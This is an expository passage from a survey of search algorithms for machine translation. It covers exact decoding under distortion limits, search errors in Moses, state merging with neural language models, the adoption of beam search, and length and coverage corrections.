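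A derivation can first move forward through the sentence, translating either the last two words of each block or only the last one. It then moves back, translating the second word of each block, and finally moves forward again to translate the remaining words. No jump is longer than 5. After the first pass, the third word of each block may or may not be translated, independently of the other blocks. A sentence of n words, including the two marks, has (n − 2)/4 blocks, so there are at least 2^((n−2)/4) coverage vectors. For n = 82, this is more than a million.

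A second restriction, the gap constraint, prevents this. After each phrase, the jump back to the leftmost untranslated word must also be within the limit. Suppose the coverage vector is 111001101000, so that word 4 is the leftmost gap and word 9 is the last translated word. Returning from word 9 to word 4 is a jump of length 6, so the gap constraint rules out this vector when the limit is 4. Every word before the leftmost gap is translated and every word far beyond it is not, so only a window of about d words can vary. This leaves about 2ᵈ patterns for each position of the gap, or 16 for d = 4, however long the sentence is.

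The two restrictions were easy to confuse because early descriptions of the decoders did not mention the second. Moore and Quirk used a version of it when they reimplemented Pharaoh, believing that the original worked in roughly this way, but they found no published account. Chang and Collins (2011), in *Exact Decoding of Phrase-Based Translation Models through Lagrangian Relaxation*, learned of it from Koehn because the Moses manual did not document it. In 2009, Adam Lopez gave a running time for the distortion limit alone that was polynomial in sentence length, but he later corrected it to exponential.

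### An exact method for a fixed distortion limit

Chang and Collins showed in their 2017 paper that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed distortion limit, even without the gap constraint. Their algorithm differs from the one that can take exponential time on the constructed sentence. Knight's hardness proof does not contradict their result, because it allows unlimited reordering.

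Their algorithm goes through the source sentence strictly from left to right and builds the translation in separate fragments. In their example, the translation is "we must also take these criticisms seriously", and the source word for "take" comes last. The algorithm first builds "we must also". The next source words translate to "these criticisms", which cannot be attached yet, so the algorithm starts a second fragment and extends it with "seriously". Finally, it adds "take", which joins the two fragments.

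With a bigram language model, future scores depend only on the ends of the fragments, so the state records the first and last target word of each fragment and their source positions. Two hypotheses that match on these can merge. Any fragment end that still needs a neighbour must lie within about d words of the current source position, because the missing phrase comes from further right and the jump cannot exceed d. The number of open ends therefore depends on d and not on sentence length.

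This idea comes from a special case of the travelling-salesman problem in which the cities are numbered and roads connect only cities with nearby numbers. An algorithm for that case was already known. For translation, the running time is

O(n · d! · l · h^(d+1))

where n is the sentence length, l is the largest number of phrase-table entries starting at any one source position, and h measures how many different translations a source word can have. The time is linear in n, but it rises steeply with d. If h is 10, the factor d! · h^(d+1) is 2.4 million for d = 4 and about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ for d = 10. Chang and Collins left practical tests to future work.

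### Exact search with prices for source words

By then, researchers had used two other exact decoders to measure how often beam search failed. Chang and Collins published the first in 2011. Their method starts with a dynamic program that records only how many source words the translation has covered and the most recent run of covered words, instead of the full coverage vector. This makes it fast, but it can translate some words twice and leave others out.

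To correct this, they gave each source word i a number u(i), initially 0, which the dynamic program adds to the score whenever a phrase covers that word. After each round, the algorithm lowers u(i) for every word that the translation covered more than once, raises it for every word left uncovered, and runs the dynamic program again.

For a 13-token German sentence about postal services, the first round gave "the quality and also the and the quality and also", which covered two words three times and left seven out. The translation from the seventh round covered every word exactly once and included "the quality and the regular distribution should continue to be guaranteed".

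The algorithm can then stop with a proof that this translation is the best one. Let y(i) be the number of times a derivation y covers word i. Each round finds

L(u) = max [score(y) + ∑ᵢ u(i) · (y(i) − 1)]

over all derivations the simplified program allows, valid or not. For a valid derivation, every y(i) is 1, so the sum is 0. L(u) is therefore at least as high as the score of the best valid derivation. If the derivation that reaches this maximum is itself valid, no other valid derivation can score higher.

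When no set of penalties leads to a valid derivation for a sentence, the algorithm adds an exact coverage bit for each of the few words it most often gets wrong. Each bit doubles the number of states, but most sentences need none.

Chang and Collins tested the method on 1,824 German sentences of up to 50 words, with a trigram model, a distortion limit of 4 and ten English translations per German phrase. They found provably best derivations for 1,818 sentences (99.67%), including 1,436 that needed no extra bits. The method took an average of 121 seconds per sentence, but the average ranged from less than a second for sentences of up to ten words to 680 seconds for those of 41 to 50. A commercial integer-programming solver took an average of 2,708 seconds on sentences of only 11 to 15 words.

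### The search errors of Moses

Chang and Collins used these exact solutions to count how often Moses missed the best derivation. They first ran Moses with the distortion limit but without the gap constraint. The BLEU scores in each row cover only the sentences that Moses could translate.

| Beam size | Sentences without a translation | Search errors in the rest | BLEU, Moses | BLEU, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
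| 100 | 650 of 1,818 | 214 of 1,168 (18.3%) | 27.35 | 27.32 |
| 200 | 531 of 1,818 | 207 of 1,287 (16.1%) | 27.06 | 26.99 |
| 1,000 | 342 of 1,818 | 115 of 1,476 (7.8%) | 26.57 | 26.61 |
| 10,000 | 169 of 1,818 | 68 of 1,649 (4.1%) | 25.65 | 25.66 |

Moses often produced no translation for a sentence because hypotheses can leave gaps that no permitted jump can reach. If these hypotheses fill a stack, they displace the ones that could still be completed. BLEU scores are comparable only within a row because larger beams let Moses translate more sentences.

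With the gap constraint switched on, as in normal use, Moses could not have found the best derivation for 270 sentences with any beam, because that derivation broke the constraint. In the other 1,548 sentences, Moses made two search errors with a beam of 100 and none with a beam of 200 or more. The losses were small compared with the average best score of −23.4. In 239 of the 272 sentences where Moses missed the best derivation for either reason, the derivation it found scored less than 1 below the best.

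Removing these errors barely changed the BLEU score. Over all 1,818 sentences, exact search scored 24.54, and Moses scored 24.48 with the gap constraint and a beam of 100. Without the constraint, exact search was slightly worse than Moses at the two smaller beam sizes and slightly better at the two larger ones. Chang and Collins called the search errors "benign", at least for this model and language pair.

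Three years earlier, Zens and Ney had reached a different conclusion, that search errors did serious harm. When they varied the amount of pruning, derivations with higher model scores also had much better BLEU scores. But their tests included extremely narrow beams, a jump limit of 10 words and a language pair with very different word orders. Their results show that a poor search can ruin a translation, while Chang and Collins's results concern a search that was already nearly exact.

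### Larger language models

Chang and Collins used a trigram model and a small phrase table. In *Exact Decoding for Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation*, Aziz, Dymetman and Specia (2014) asked whether beam search did as well with the larger models of real systems. They kept the distortion limit and the gap constraint, so coverage took up little of the state. The main obstacle was now the language model, because with a 5-gram model the state includes the last four target words, and these have far too many combinations to list.

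Their decoder begins with an optimistic version of the language model, which scores each phrase separately and gives each word the highest probability it could have after any earlier words. The best derivation under this version is easy to find, and its optimistic score is at least as high as the true score of every derivation. If its true score equals its optimistic score, it is the best derivation. Otherwise, the decoder adds one word of context to the states along this derivation, which makes their scores more accurate, and searches again.

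This method found the best derivation, to within 0.001 in score, for all 3,003 sentences of a standard German-to-English test set. With a distortion limit of 4, it averaged 21 seconds per sentence with a trigram model, 50 with a 4-gram model and 106 with a 5-gram model. Raising the limit to 6 increased the trigram time to 162 seconds.

Aziz and colleagues compared the exact results with ordinary beam search and with cube pruning, a faster variant that does not score every possible extension. Cube pruning generates extensions roughly in order of score and stops when the stack is full. The three numbers in each table cell are for language models of order 3, 4 and 5, all with a distortion limit of 4.

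| Beam size | Search errors, beam search | Search errors, cube pruning | BLEU, cube pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 938 / 1,294 / 1,475 | 2,168 / 2,347 / 2,377 | 20.47 / 20.71 / 20.69 |
| 100 | 19 / 60 / 112 | 613 / 999 / 1,126 | 21.14 / 21.73 / 21.76 |
| 1,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 29 / 102 / 167 | 21.27 / 21.89 / 21.91 |
| 10,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 7 | 21.29 / 21.92 / 21.93 |
| Exact search | – | – | 21.29 / 21.92 / 21.93 |

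Beam search made more errors with larger language models, because fewer hypotheses share a state and can merge. But a beam of 500 was enough to find the best derivation of every sentence with all three models.

Better search did improve translations when the beam was very narrow. With the 5-gram model, exact search scored 1.24 BLEU points more than cube pruning with a beam of 10. With a beam of 100, the difference was only 0.17, even though cube pruning still missed the best derivation in more than a third of the sentences. With a beam of 1,000, it was 0.02. With a beam of 100, changing the model helped more than improving the search. Moving from a trigram to a 4-gram model under exact search added 0.63 points, about four times as much as removing all of cube pruning's search errors with the trigram model.

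Exact search never lowered the BLEU score in these tests. One likely reason is that the developers had tuned the model's weights for BLEU using a wide beam, so derivations with high scores tended to be good translations. The distortion limit also excluded many derivations with bad word order, and the search was exact only among the rest.

Aziz and colleagues' search was manageable partly because few of the decoder's states had to record the full context. With the 5-gram model, the decoder ended with about 6,000 states per sentence on average, and only about 100 of them recorded all four previous words. Most recorded one or two, which was enough to prove that no other derivation scored higher.

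## 2010 to 2014: neural models remove the small state

Phrase-based decoders could merge hypotheses because their n-gram language models used only the last few words as context. But Vaswani, Zhao and colleagues (2013) point out in *Decoding with Large-Scale Neural Language Models Improves Translation* that an n-gram model cannot reliably estimate the probability of a word sequence that is rare in its training data, because it has no information about which words are similar. Neural language models represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and similar words can have similar vectors.

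Researchers used two designs for neural language models. A feed-forward network reads a fixed number of previous words, such as four, so it has the same state as a 5-gram model. A recurrent network reads the words one at a time and carries information about all of them forward. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published a widely used recurrent language model in 2010.

### How a network carries the past

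A recurrent network stores its information about the past in a hidden vector, h. After each new word yₜ, it updates this vector:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, yₜ)

It then predicts the next word from hₜ. Auli and Gao (2014), in *Decoder Integration and Expected BLEU Training for Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, used a hidden vector of 100 numbers and the update

hₜ = tanh(U · wₜ + W · hₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is a vector that identifies the new word, U and W are matrices of weights learned in training, and the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

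The hidden vector is the model's state, as the previous tag was in the tagging example. But a tag has only a few possible values, while the hidden vector is generally different for every prefix.

A made-up network with a single hidden number shows why. Let hₜ = tanh(u + 0.5 · hₜ₋₁), starting from 0, where u is 1 for "the", −1 for "an" and 0.2 for "old". The hidden number is 0.76 after "the" and −0.76 after "an". It is 0.52 after "the old" and −0.18 after "an old", whereas a bigram model would be in the same state after both prefixes. If another word with u = 0.2 follows, the two numbers become 0.43 and 0.11, so the first word still has an effect, though a smaller one.

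Neural translation systems add information about the source sentence to each state update. In *Towards Decoding as Continuous Optimisation in Neural Machine Translation*, Hoang, Haffari and Cohn (2017) describe a typical system, in which the new state depends on the previous state, the last target word and a weighted summary of the source words. They call such models "non-Markov" and note that this rules out exact dynamic programming.

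The transformer, a 2017 design that most large language models now use, relies on attention instead of a chain of updates from one token to the next. At each position, the network computes a weighted sum of the vectors at all earlier positions, and it repeats this over many layers. The first token can therefore affect the latest prediction directly, however many tokens lie between them. The final vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Later steps also use the vectors at earlier positions, so the full state grows with the text.

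*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost never produce the same final vector in a standard transformer language model. For any two texts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a function of the network's weights. This function is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

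One choice of weights that gives a non-zero distance is enough to rule out the first case. If the texts differ before their last token, one such choice makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random initial weights then have zero probability of being in the exceptional set, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that coarse rounding could make two vectors equal, though they found no such case in billions of comparisons on six language models. The theorem shows that the vectors differ, but not that they lead to very different predictions.

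### From a grid to a tree

Suppose a search holds two prefixes, "the old" with probability 0.30 and "an old" with probability 0.20. The table uses invented probabilities to compare their best continuations under a bigram model and a neural model.

| Prefix | Probability | Best next word, bigram model | Result | Best next word, neural model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old | 0.30 | man (0.3) | 0.09 | man (0.3) | 0.09 |
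| an old | 0.20 | man (0.3) | 0.06 | oak (0.9) | 0.18 |

Both prefixes end in "old", so under the bigram model the search can merge them and safely drop "an old". Under the neural model, the two prefixes can have different continuations. A search that dropped "an old" would return "the old man" at 0.09 and miss "an old oak" at 0.18.

The hypotheses of a bigram model form a grid with one point for each word at each position, and paths that reach the same point can merge. A neural model's hypotheses form a tree instead, so paths never merge once they split. With a vocabulary of three words and an output of ten words, the grid has 30 points and dynamic programming computes 84 scores, while the tree has 88,572 points.

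The lack of a small state rules out this shortcut but does not prove that no other fast method exists, so *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* needs a separate argument for its hardness result.

### Why a finite context window does not help

Real language models have a context window, a limit on the number of tokens they can read at once. In a formal sense, this makes them Markov models after all. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain in which each state is a whole sequence of up to K tokens. The number of states is

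T + T² + … + Tᴷ

With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences of one to three tokens. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model with this vocabulary and window on a sequence of zeros and ones, and wrote out its complete table of transition probabilities. They estimated that the same table for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries.

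When a text is longer than the model's window of K tokens, the model drops the oldest tokens. Two long texts with the same last K tokens then share a state, and a search could merge them. But outputs such as translated sentences are usually much shorter than the window, so every prefix is a separate state. Each of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens then has its own state, and dynamic programming would amount to an exhaustive search.

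### Fixed-window networks in phrase-based decoders

Merging is useful when the model's window is only a few words. Holger Schwenk and others had applied feed-forward language models to translation before 2013, but according to Vaswani and colleagues, researchers had mostly used neural models for reranking. In reranking, a decoder with an n-gram model produces a list of finished translations, often 100 or 1,000, and the neural model then rescores them. This avoids the search problem, but it cannot recover a good translation that the decoder has discarded.

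For feed-forward models, the main obstacle was computing time. To turn a network's scores into probabilities, a program normally has to sum over the whole vocabulary at every step. Vaswani and colleagues trained their network so that this sum stayed close to 1, letting the decoder skip it. One lookup took about 40 microseconds. The network predicted each word from the previous four, so they could add it to a decoder like an ordinary 5-gram model.

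On three Chinese-to-English test sets, reranking with this network raised the BLEU score by at most 0.4 points. Using the same network inside the decoder raised it by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The improvements for European languages were smaller.

*Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Devlin, Zbib and colleagues, 2014) added source words to the model's input. The network predicted each target word from the previous three target words and a window of 11 source words, centred on the source word that corresponded to the new target word. The larger context barely affected the merging of hypotheses. The source sentence is the same for all hypotheses, so the decoder only had to store the position of the corresponding source word alongside the target words already in the state.

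They also trained the network to keep its scores close to true probabilities and computed much of its first layer in advance. Together, these changes raised the speed from 110 lookups per second to 1.43 million and lowered the BLEU score by about 0.3 points.

For Arabic web-forum posts, the system without neural models had a BLEU score of 40.2. Reranking 1,000 translations with a recurrent language model raised this to 41.3, and reranking with Devlin and colleagues' network instead raised it to 41.7. Using their network inside the decoder raised the score to 42.8, and reranking with the recurrent model then added only 0.1. Their network had only a short memory, but using it during the search helped more than reranking afterwards with the recurrent model, whose memory was unlimited. Part of this advantage came from the source words, which the recurrent model did not take as input, but the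 gain from 41.7 to 42.8 came from using the same network during the search.

### Recurrent networks and approximate merging

Recurrent networks were harder to add to a decoder because their predictions depend on the whole translation so far. *Joint Language and Translation Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Auli, Galley and colleagues, 2013) explains that this history is easy to store, since the hidden vector already contains it, but that hypotheses a decoder used to treat as equivalent may now differ.

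They tested the effect by making a decoder merge hypotheses only if they matched over a much longer context, up to 100 words. The BLEU score fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points. The decoder could merge far fewer hypotheses, so the beam contained less variety. A more detailed state can therefore make beam search worse if the beam size stays the same.

A phrase-based decoder can output its search as a lattice, a graph in which merged hypotheses share points, so a graph of moderate size contains an exponential number of translations. Auli and colleagues still merged hypotheses, but at each point they kept the hidden vectors of the k best histories and discarded the rest. The table gives their results for French-to-English translation and the time rescoring added per sentence.

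| Method | BLEU | Added seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrent model | 28.25 | – |
| Rescoring the 100 best translations | 28.90 | 0.470 |
| Rescoring the 1,000 best translations | 28.99 | 3.920 |
| Rescoring the lattice, k = 1 | 29.00 | 0.093 |
| Rescoring the lattice, k = 10 | 29.04 | 0.599 |
| Rescoring the lattice, k = 100 | 29.03 | 4.531 |

Keeping one hidden vector per point matched the BLEU score of rescoring 1,000 translations and was about 40 times faster. Keeping more vectors found translations with higher model scores, so discarding histories did cause search errors, but they had almost no effect on BLEU. Auli and colleagues attribute this to how similar the merged hypotheses are, since they translate the same source words and end in the same target words. Their hidden vectors are therefore likely to be similar too. Cases like "an old oak" are possible but less likely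 when both prefixes translate the same part of the source.

Devlin and colleagues wrote that a recurrent model of this kind could not be used in decoding. In the same year, Auli and Gao used one inside a phrase-based decoder by keeping only the best hidden vector for each ordinary n-gram state. To estimate future costs, they scored each phrase as if nothing came before it. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over their test sets.

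| Use of the recurrent model | French to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.53 | 20.58 |
| Rescoring the 100 best translations | 25.25 | 21.21 |
| Rescoring the lattice | 25.72 | 21.38 |
| Inside the decoder | 26.06 | 21.61 |

Decoding with the recurrent model gave the best results for both language pairs, even though the merging was no longer exact.

### Merging in neural translation

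Fully neural translation systems have no coverage vector, so two hypotheses that end in the same words may have translated different parts of the source sentence. In *Exploring Recombination for Efficient Decoding of Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) nevertheless tried to bring merging back by treating two hypotheses as equivalent if their last four words matched and their lengths differed by at most one word. The length limit made merged hypotheses less likely to have covered different information.

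At each step, their beam search goes through the candidates from best to worst. It drops a candidate if an equivalent hypothesis with a higher score is already in the beam or is an earlier step of a hypothesis in the beam. This leaves room for a different candidate. To compare hypotheses of different lengths, the search adds a fixed reward for each word.

In one Chinese-to-English example, the beam contained three hypotheses that ended in "workers of these two cities". The first began "according to some sources, the", the second was the same but without "the", and the third began "it has been reported that the". The network continued all three with "have already set up". From the scores that Zhang and colleagues report, the probabilities of these four words were 0.39, 0.33 and 0.34, respectively. An exact merge would require the three hypotheses to give equal probabilities for this and every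 other continuation. Here, the probabilities are close enough that dropping a hypothesis would matter only if its score was already close to that of the one kept.

Such cases were common. With a beam width of 10, the search dropped an average of 22.5 hypotheses per sentence through merging. The hidden vectors of merged hypotheses had an average cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

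The main benefit of merging was speed. A beam width of 6 with merging gave about the same BLEU score as a width of 12 without it. The scores were 37.17 against 37.11 for Chinese to English, and 24.64 against 24.67 for English to German. The narrower beam was about twice as fast, producing over 200 tokens per second instead of around 100. At large beam widths, merging still improved Chinese to English translation but made little difference for English to German.

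Merging also let the search reach more translations. Zhang and colleagues used the reference translations to pick the best candidates found with a beam width of 10. These had a BLEU score of 47.83 with merging and 42.57 without it. Ordinary beam search needed a width of 100 to exceed 47.83.

The drawback of merging was a less reliable search. At a beam width of 10, merging led to an output with a higher model score for 29.1% of the Chinese sentences but a lower one for 15.7%. Widening the ordinary beam from 10 to 16 raised the score for 28.2% of the sentences and lowered it for only 5.6%.

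## 2012 to 2017: neural translation adopts beam search

Beam search works even when no two hypotheses share a state, so researchers could use it with recurrent networks. Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to a network that turns speech into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. He wanted the most probable output, which is hard to find because each prediction may depend on all earlier outputs. He chose a beam search of fixed width because it works for sequences of any length and lets the user trade accuracy against computation.

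His search moves through the speech signal, and at each moment the network outputs either a phoneme or nothing. Several paths can therefore produce the same phonemes at different times, and the search adds the probabilities of those paths. This merging is exact, because paths with the same output so far have the same future probabilities.

A month later, *High-dimensional sequence transduction* (Boulanger-Lewandowski, Bengio and Vincent, 2012) used beam search with a recurrent network that transcribes the notes in a music recording. Beam search raised accuracy by 0.5% to 18% over greedy search. But on long recordings, the beam sometimes filled up with hypotheses that differed at only a few moments.

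The same researchers returned to this problem in *Audio Chord Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), which already called beam search "an established algorithm" for such networks. They changed it to keep only the best hypothesis for each possible latest chord, an approximate form of recombination. Their version reached its highest accuracy at a width of about 10 and took 10 minutes for the whole dataset. Ordinary beam search needed a width of more than 500 and took 38 hours.

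### The first neural translation systems

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used beam search in a large neural translation system. One recurrent network encoded the English sentence as a vector, and another generated the French translation from it. Their best results came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

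| System | Beam width | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | – | 33.30 |
| One neural model | 12 | 30.59 |
| Ensemble of two | 12 | 33.27 |
| Ensemble of five | 1 | 33.00 |
| Ensemble of five | 2 | 34.50 |
| Ensemble of five | 12 | 34.81 |

Widening the beam from 1 to 2 raised the score by 1.50 points, and widening it from 2 to 12 added only 0.31. The ensemble scored slightly below the phrase-based baseline with greedy search but above it with a beam width of 2. Sutskever and colleagues described this as the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based one on a large translation task.

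Improving the model still raised the score more than widening the beam. An ensemble of five models with a beam width of 2 needs 10 network evaluations per token and scores almost 4 points higher than a single model with a beam width of 12, which needs 12. The highest score, 36.5, came from using the ensemble to rescore the 1,000 best translations from the phrase-based system.

In the same month, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Attention gives the network a new weighted summary of the source sentence for each output word. They described their use of beam search in one sentence, citing Graves, Boulanger-Lewandowski and Sutskever. Their best model had a BLEU score of 28.45, against 33.30 for Moses. On sentences without words unknown to the model, it scored 36.15 and Moses scored 35.63.

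Cho (2016) wrote in *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* that greedy search and beam search were standard and that few people were studying alternatives. His English-to-Czech system had a BLEU score of 16.66 with greedy search, 18.56 with a beam width of 5 and 18.59 with a beam width of 10.

Google then used beam search in its public translation service. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, usually kept 8 to 12 hypotheses and found that keeping only 4 or 2 lowered BLEU only slightly. In a human evaluation on simple sentences, the system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based system.

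These papers give only brief reasons for using beam search. Exact search was infeasible, beam search gave better results than greedy search, and Sutskever and colleagues added that it was "simple to implement". The success of phrase-based decoders such as Moses probably helped, but this is an inference, because Graves, Sutskever and Bahdanau do not mention phrase-based decoding when they introduce their searches, and Bahdanau cites earlier work on speech and music. They also could not cite a hardness proof for recurrent networks, because the first one came later.

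### The algorithm step by step

The neural version, as Sutskever and colleagues and Cho describe it, is the basic beam search of width k with a rule for finished outputs:

1. Run the network once for each hypothesis in the beam, extend each by every token and keep the k most probable results.
2. Move any result that ends in the end mark to a list of finished outputs. In Cho's version, k then falls by one for each finished output.
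3. Repeat until k reaches 0, then return the most probable finished output.

The program stores the hidden vector of each hypothesis, so it never has to read a prefix again from the beginning.

Suppose a system translates the German sentence "heute regnet es" (literally "today rains it") with a beam width of 2. The table uses invented probabilities and omits tokens with zero probability.

| Step | Candidates and their probabilities | Kept |
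|---|---|---|
| 1 | it 0.600; today 0.400 | both |
| 2 | it is 0.420; today it 0.320; it rains 0.180; today rain 0.080 | it is; today it |
| 3 | it is raining 0.378; today it is 0.192; today it rains 0.128; it is today 0.042 | it is raining; today it is |
| 4 | it is raining + end mark 0.208; today it is raining 0.182; it is raining today 0.170; today it is rainy 0.010 | it is raining (finished); today it is raining |
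| 5 | today it is raining + end mark 0.164; today it is raining again 0.018 | today it is raining (finished) |

The search returns "it is raining", with a probability of 0.208. This is the most probable translation, since every discarded hypothesis was already less probable, but it leaves out "today".

### What the search lost from phrase-based decoding

A phrase-based decoder could not have returned this translation, because its coverage vector would have marked "heute" as untranslated. Neural beam search groups hypotheses by the number of tokens written, and a hypothesis ends when the network generates an end-of-sentence token. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains that without an explicit record of coverage, a neural system can skip source words or translate them more than once.

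Neural beam search also lacks recombination and the estimate of future cost. In step 2 of the example, "it is" and "today it" translate different parts of the source, so they leave different words to translate. But a neural system has no phrase table and no record of which words remain, so the search compares the hypotheses only by their probabilities so far.

Beam search is a short algorithm that uses only the model's next-token probabilities, so it works the same way for translation, speech and image captions.

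### Computing cost

Beam search with width k needs about k · n network evaluations to produce n tokens. For 20 tokens, a width of 5 requires about 100 evaluations, compared with 20 for greedy search. Gu, Cho and Li (2017), in *Trainable Greedy Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, considered this linear growth a drawback for production systems.

Graphics processors (GPUs) can reduce the time beam search takes. All unfinished hypotheses have the same length and go through the same network, so a program can stack their hidden vectors into one matrix and process them together. Only the n steps must run in sequence. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, ran beam search during training and measured its speed on a GPU. Raising the width from 2 to 6 reduced the speed from 1,985 to 1,458 tokens per second, so three times as many hypotheses took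 about 1.4 times as long. Google's system also processed up to 35 sentences of similar length at once.

But parallel hardware did not always speed up translation with beam search. Wu and colleagues' system translated 6,003 sentences in 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors, 3,028 seconds with a GPU, and 384 seconds on Google's own AI chip, the TPU. They attributed the slower GPU time partly to beam search, which had to move data between the main processor and the GPU at every step. Beam search may have lasted partly because it suits parallel hardware, but the early papers do not give this as a reason for adopting it.

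### Corrections for length

Extra tokens can only lower an output's probability, so comparing finished outputs by probability tends to favour short ones. This preference can make wide beams lower translation quality, and exact searches later showed how strong it can be. Researchers responded by changing the score used to compare outputs.

The most common change, length normalisation, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens:

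score(y) = log p(y | x) / |y|

In the example, "it is raining" has a log-probability of −1.571 and four tokens, including the end mark, for an average of −0.393 per token. "Today it is raining" has a log-probability of −1.807 and five tokens, for an average of −0.361, so the longer, complete translation now has the higher score.

*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) credits Bahdanau and colleagues with introducing beam search to neural sequence generation, but Graves had already used it in 2012. He found it important for good results and noted that older speech and handwriting recognisers used similar techniques.

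Another correction adds a fixed reward γ for each token:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + γ · |y|

In the example, the longer translation scores higher if γ is greater than 0.236. Phrase-based systems had used such a reward, and the Chinese company Baidu brought it into neural translation in 2016. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) notes that the reward is easy to build into beam search because a program can also compute it for unfinished translations.

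Both corrections matter only when finished outputs are involved. They do not change the ranking of unfinished hypotheses at each step, because these all have the same length. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* argues that the corrections change the model, although researchers often present them as adjustments to the search. The paper's description is more accurate, because the corrections change which output counts as best, so even an exact search would return a different one.

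### Google's length and coverage penalties

Wu and colleagues first divided by the length, then by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1. Their final score uses a different length penalty, lp, and adds a coverage penalty, cp:

score(y) = log p(y | x) / lp(y) + cp(x, y)

lp(y) = (5 + |y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

cp(x, y) = β · ∑ᵢ log(min(∑ⱼ aᵢⱼ, 1))

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight the network assigns to source token i when it generates output token j. The inner sum is the total attention source token i receives. If this total reaches 1, the token adds no penalty, and if it is smaller, the token lowers the score. The constants α and β set the strength of the two corrections, and setting both to 0 gives ordinary beam search.

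Suppose that both constants are 0.2, and that "heute" receives a total attention of only 0.2 in the translation "it is raining", while the other source words receive at least 1. The length penalty is 1.084 and the coverage penalty is 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.322, so the score is −1.571 / 1.084 − 0.322 = −1.770. If every source word receives full attention in "today it is raining", that translation has a higher score, −1.807 / 1.108 = −1.631. The length penalty alone would still favor the shorter translation, even with α = 1, because the added 5 weakens the penalty for short outputs.

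Google tested different strengths on English-to-French translation. The table gives some of the BLEU scores.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| β = 0.2 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| β = 1 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 27.2 |

The coverage penalty alone produced the whole improvement of 1.1 points. Length correction alone raised the score by at most 0.9 points. Using both at full strength lowered the score to 27.2, well below that of ordinary beam search.

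After Wu and colleagues trained the model further to raise a measure similar to BLEU, the two corrections helped less, improving its score by only about 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to translate the full sentence during this training.

The network itself can also track coverage. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a system that records how much attention each source word has received and uses this record in its next predictions. The system made 33.2% fewer omission errors and 40.0% fewer unnecessary repetitions. This approach brought back the coverage vector without the rule that every source word must be translated exactly once.

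### When to stop

Cho's rule of reducing k after each finished output is simple, but it can continue the search longer than necessary. In the example, the best finished output after step 4 has a probability of 0.208, and the only unfinished hypothesis has a probability of 0.182. Adding tokens cannot raise a hypothesis's probability, so the search could stop without step 5. Huang, Zhao and Ma (2017) proposed this rule in *When to Finish?*: stop once no unfinished hypothesis is more probable than the best finished output. The rule guarantees the best output that this beam would ever find, but not the mode.

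The rule fails with length normalisation, because an unfinished hypothesis can improve its average by adding very probable tokens. Stopping after step 4 would miss "today it is raining", which has the better average. An unlimited word reward causes the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues therefore also proposed a bounded reward, as *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* explains:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + r · min(|y|, g · |x|)

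Here r is the reward per token and g is the average number of target words per source word. With g = 1.2 and a source sentence of 20 words, rewards stop at 24 words. This cap limits the total future reward, so the search can calculate when no unfinished hypothesis can still outscore the best finished one.

Wu and colleagues used a less strict method. They ignored any next token whose log-probability was more than 3 below that of the best token, making it less than about 5% as probable. After finding a finished output, they also discarded any others that scored more than 3 below the best. This made the search 30% to 40% faster on CPUs than simply stopping at twice the source length.

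Best-first beam search, which Meister, Vieira and Cotterell published in 2020, avoids more of the unnecessary work. It keeps hypotheses of all lengths in one queue and always extends the most probable one, but never extends more than k hypotheses of the same length. If extending a hypothesis can only lower its score, the first finished output to reach the front of the queue is the one that ordinary beam search would return. On the example, Cho's version needs eight network evaluations, stopping after step 4 needs seven, and best-first beam search needs six, because it never extends "today it is". However, its order of work is less regular, because it no longer processes all hypotheses of one length together.

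### Rival decoders

Several researchers tried to improve on beam search in 2016 and 2017, but their methods did not replace it. The papers do not explain why, so the reasons given here are inferred from their results. Most of the improvements were large over greedy search but much smaller over beam search. The methods also needed extra training, careful settings or a good first translation, whereas beam search works with any trained model and needs little more than a choice of width.

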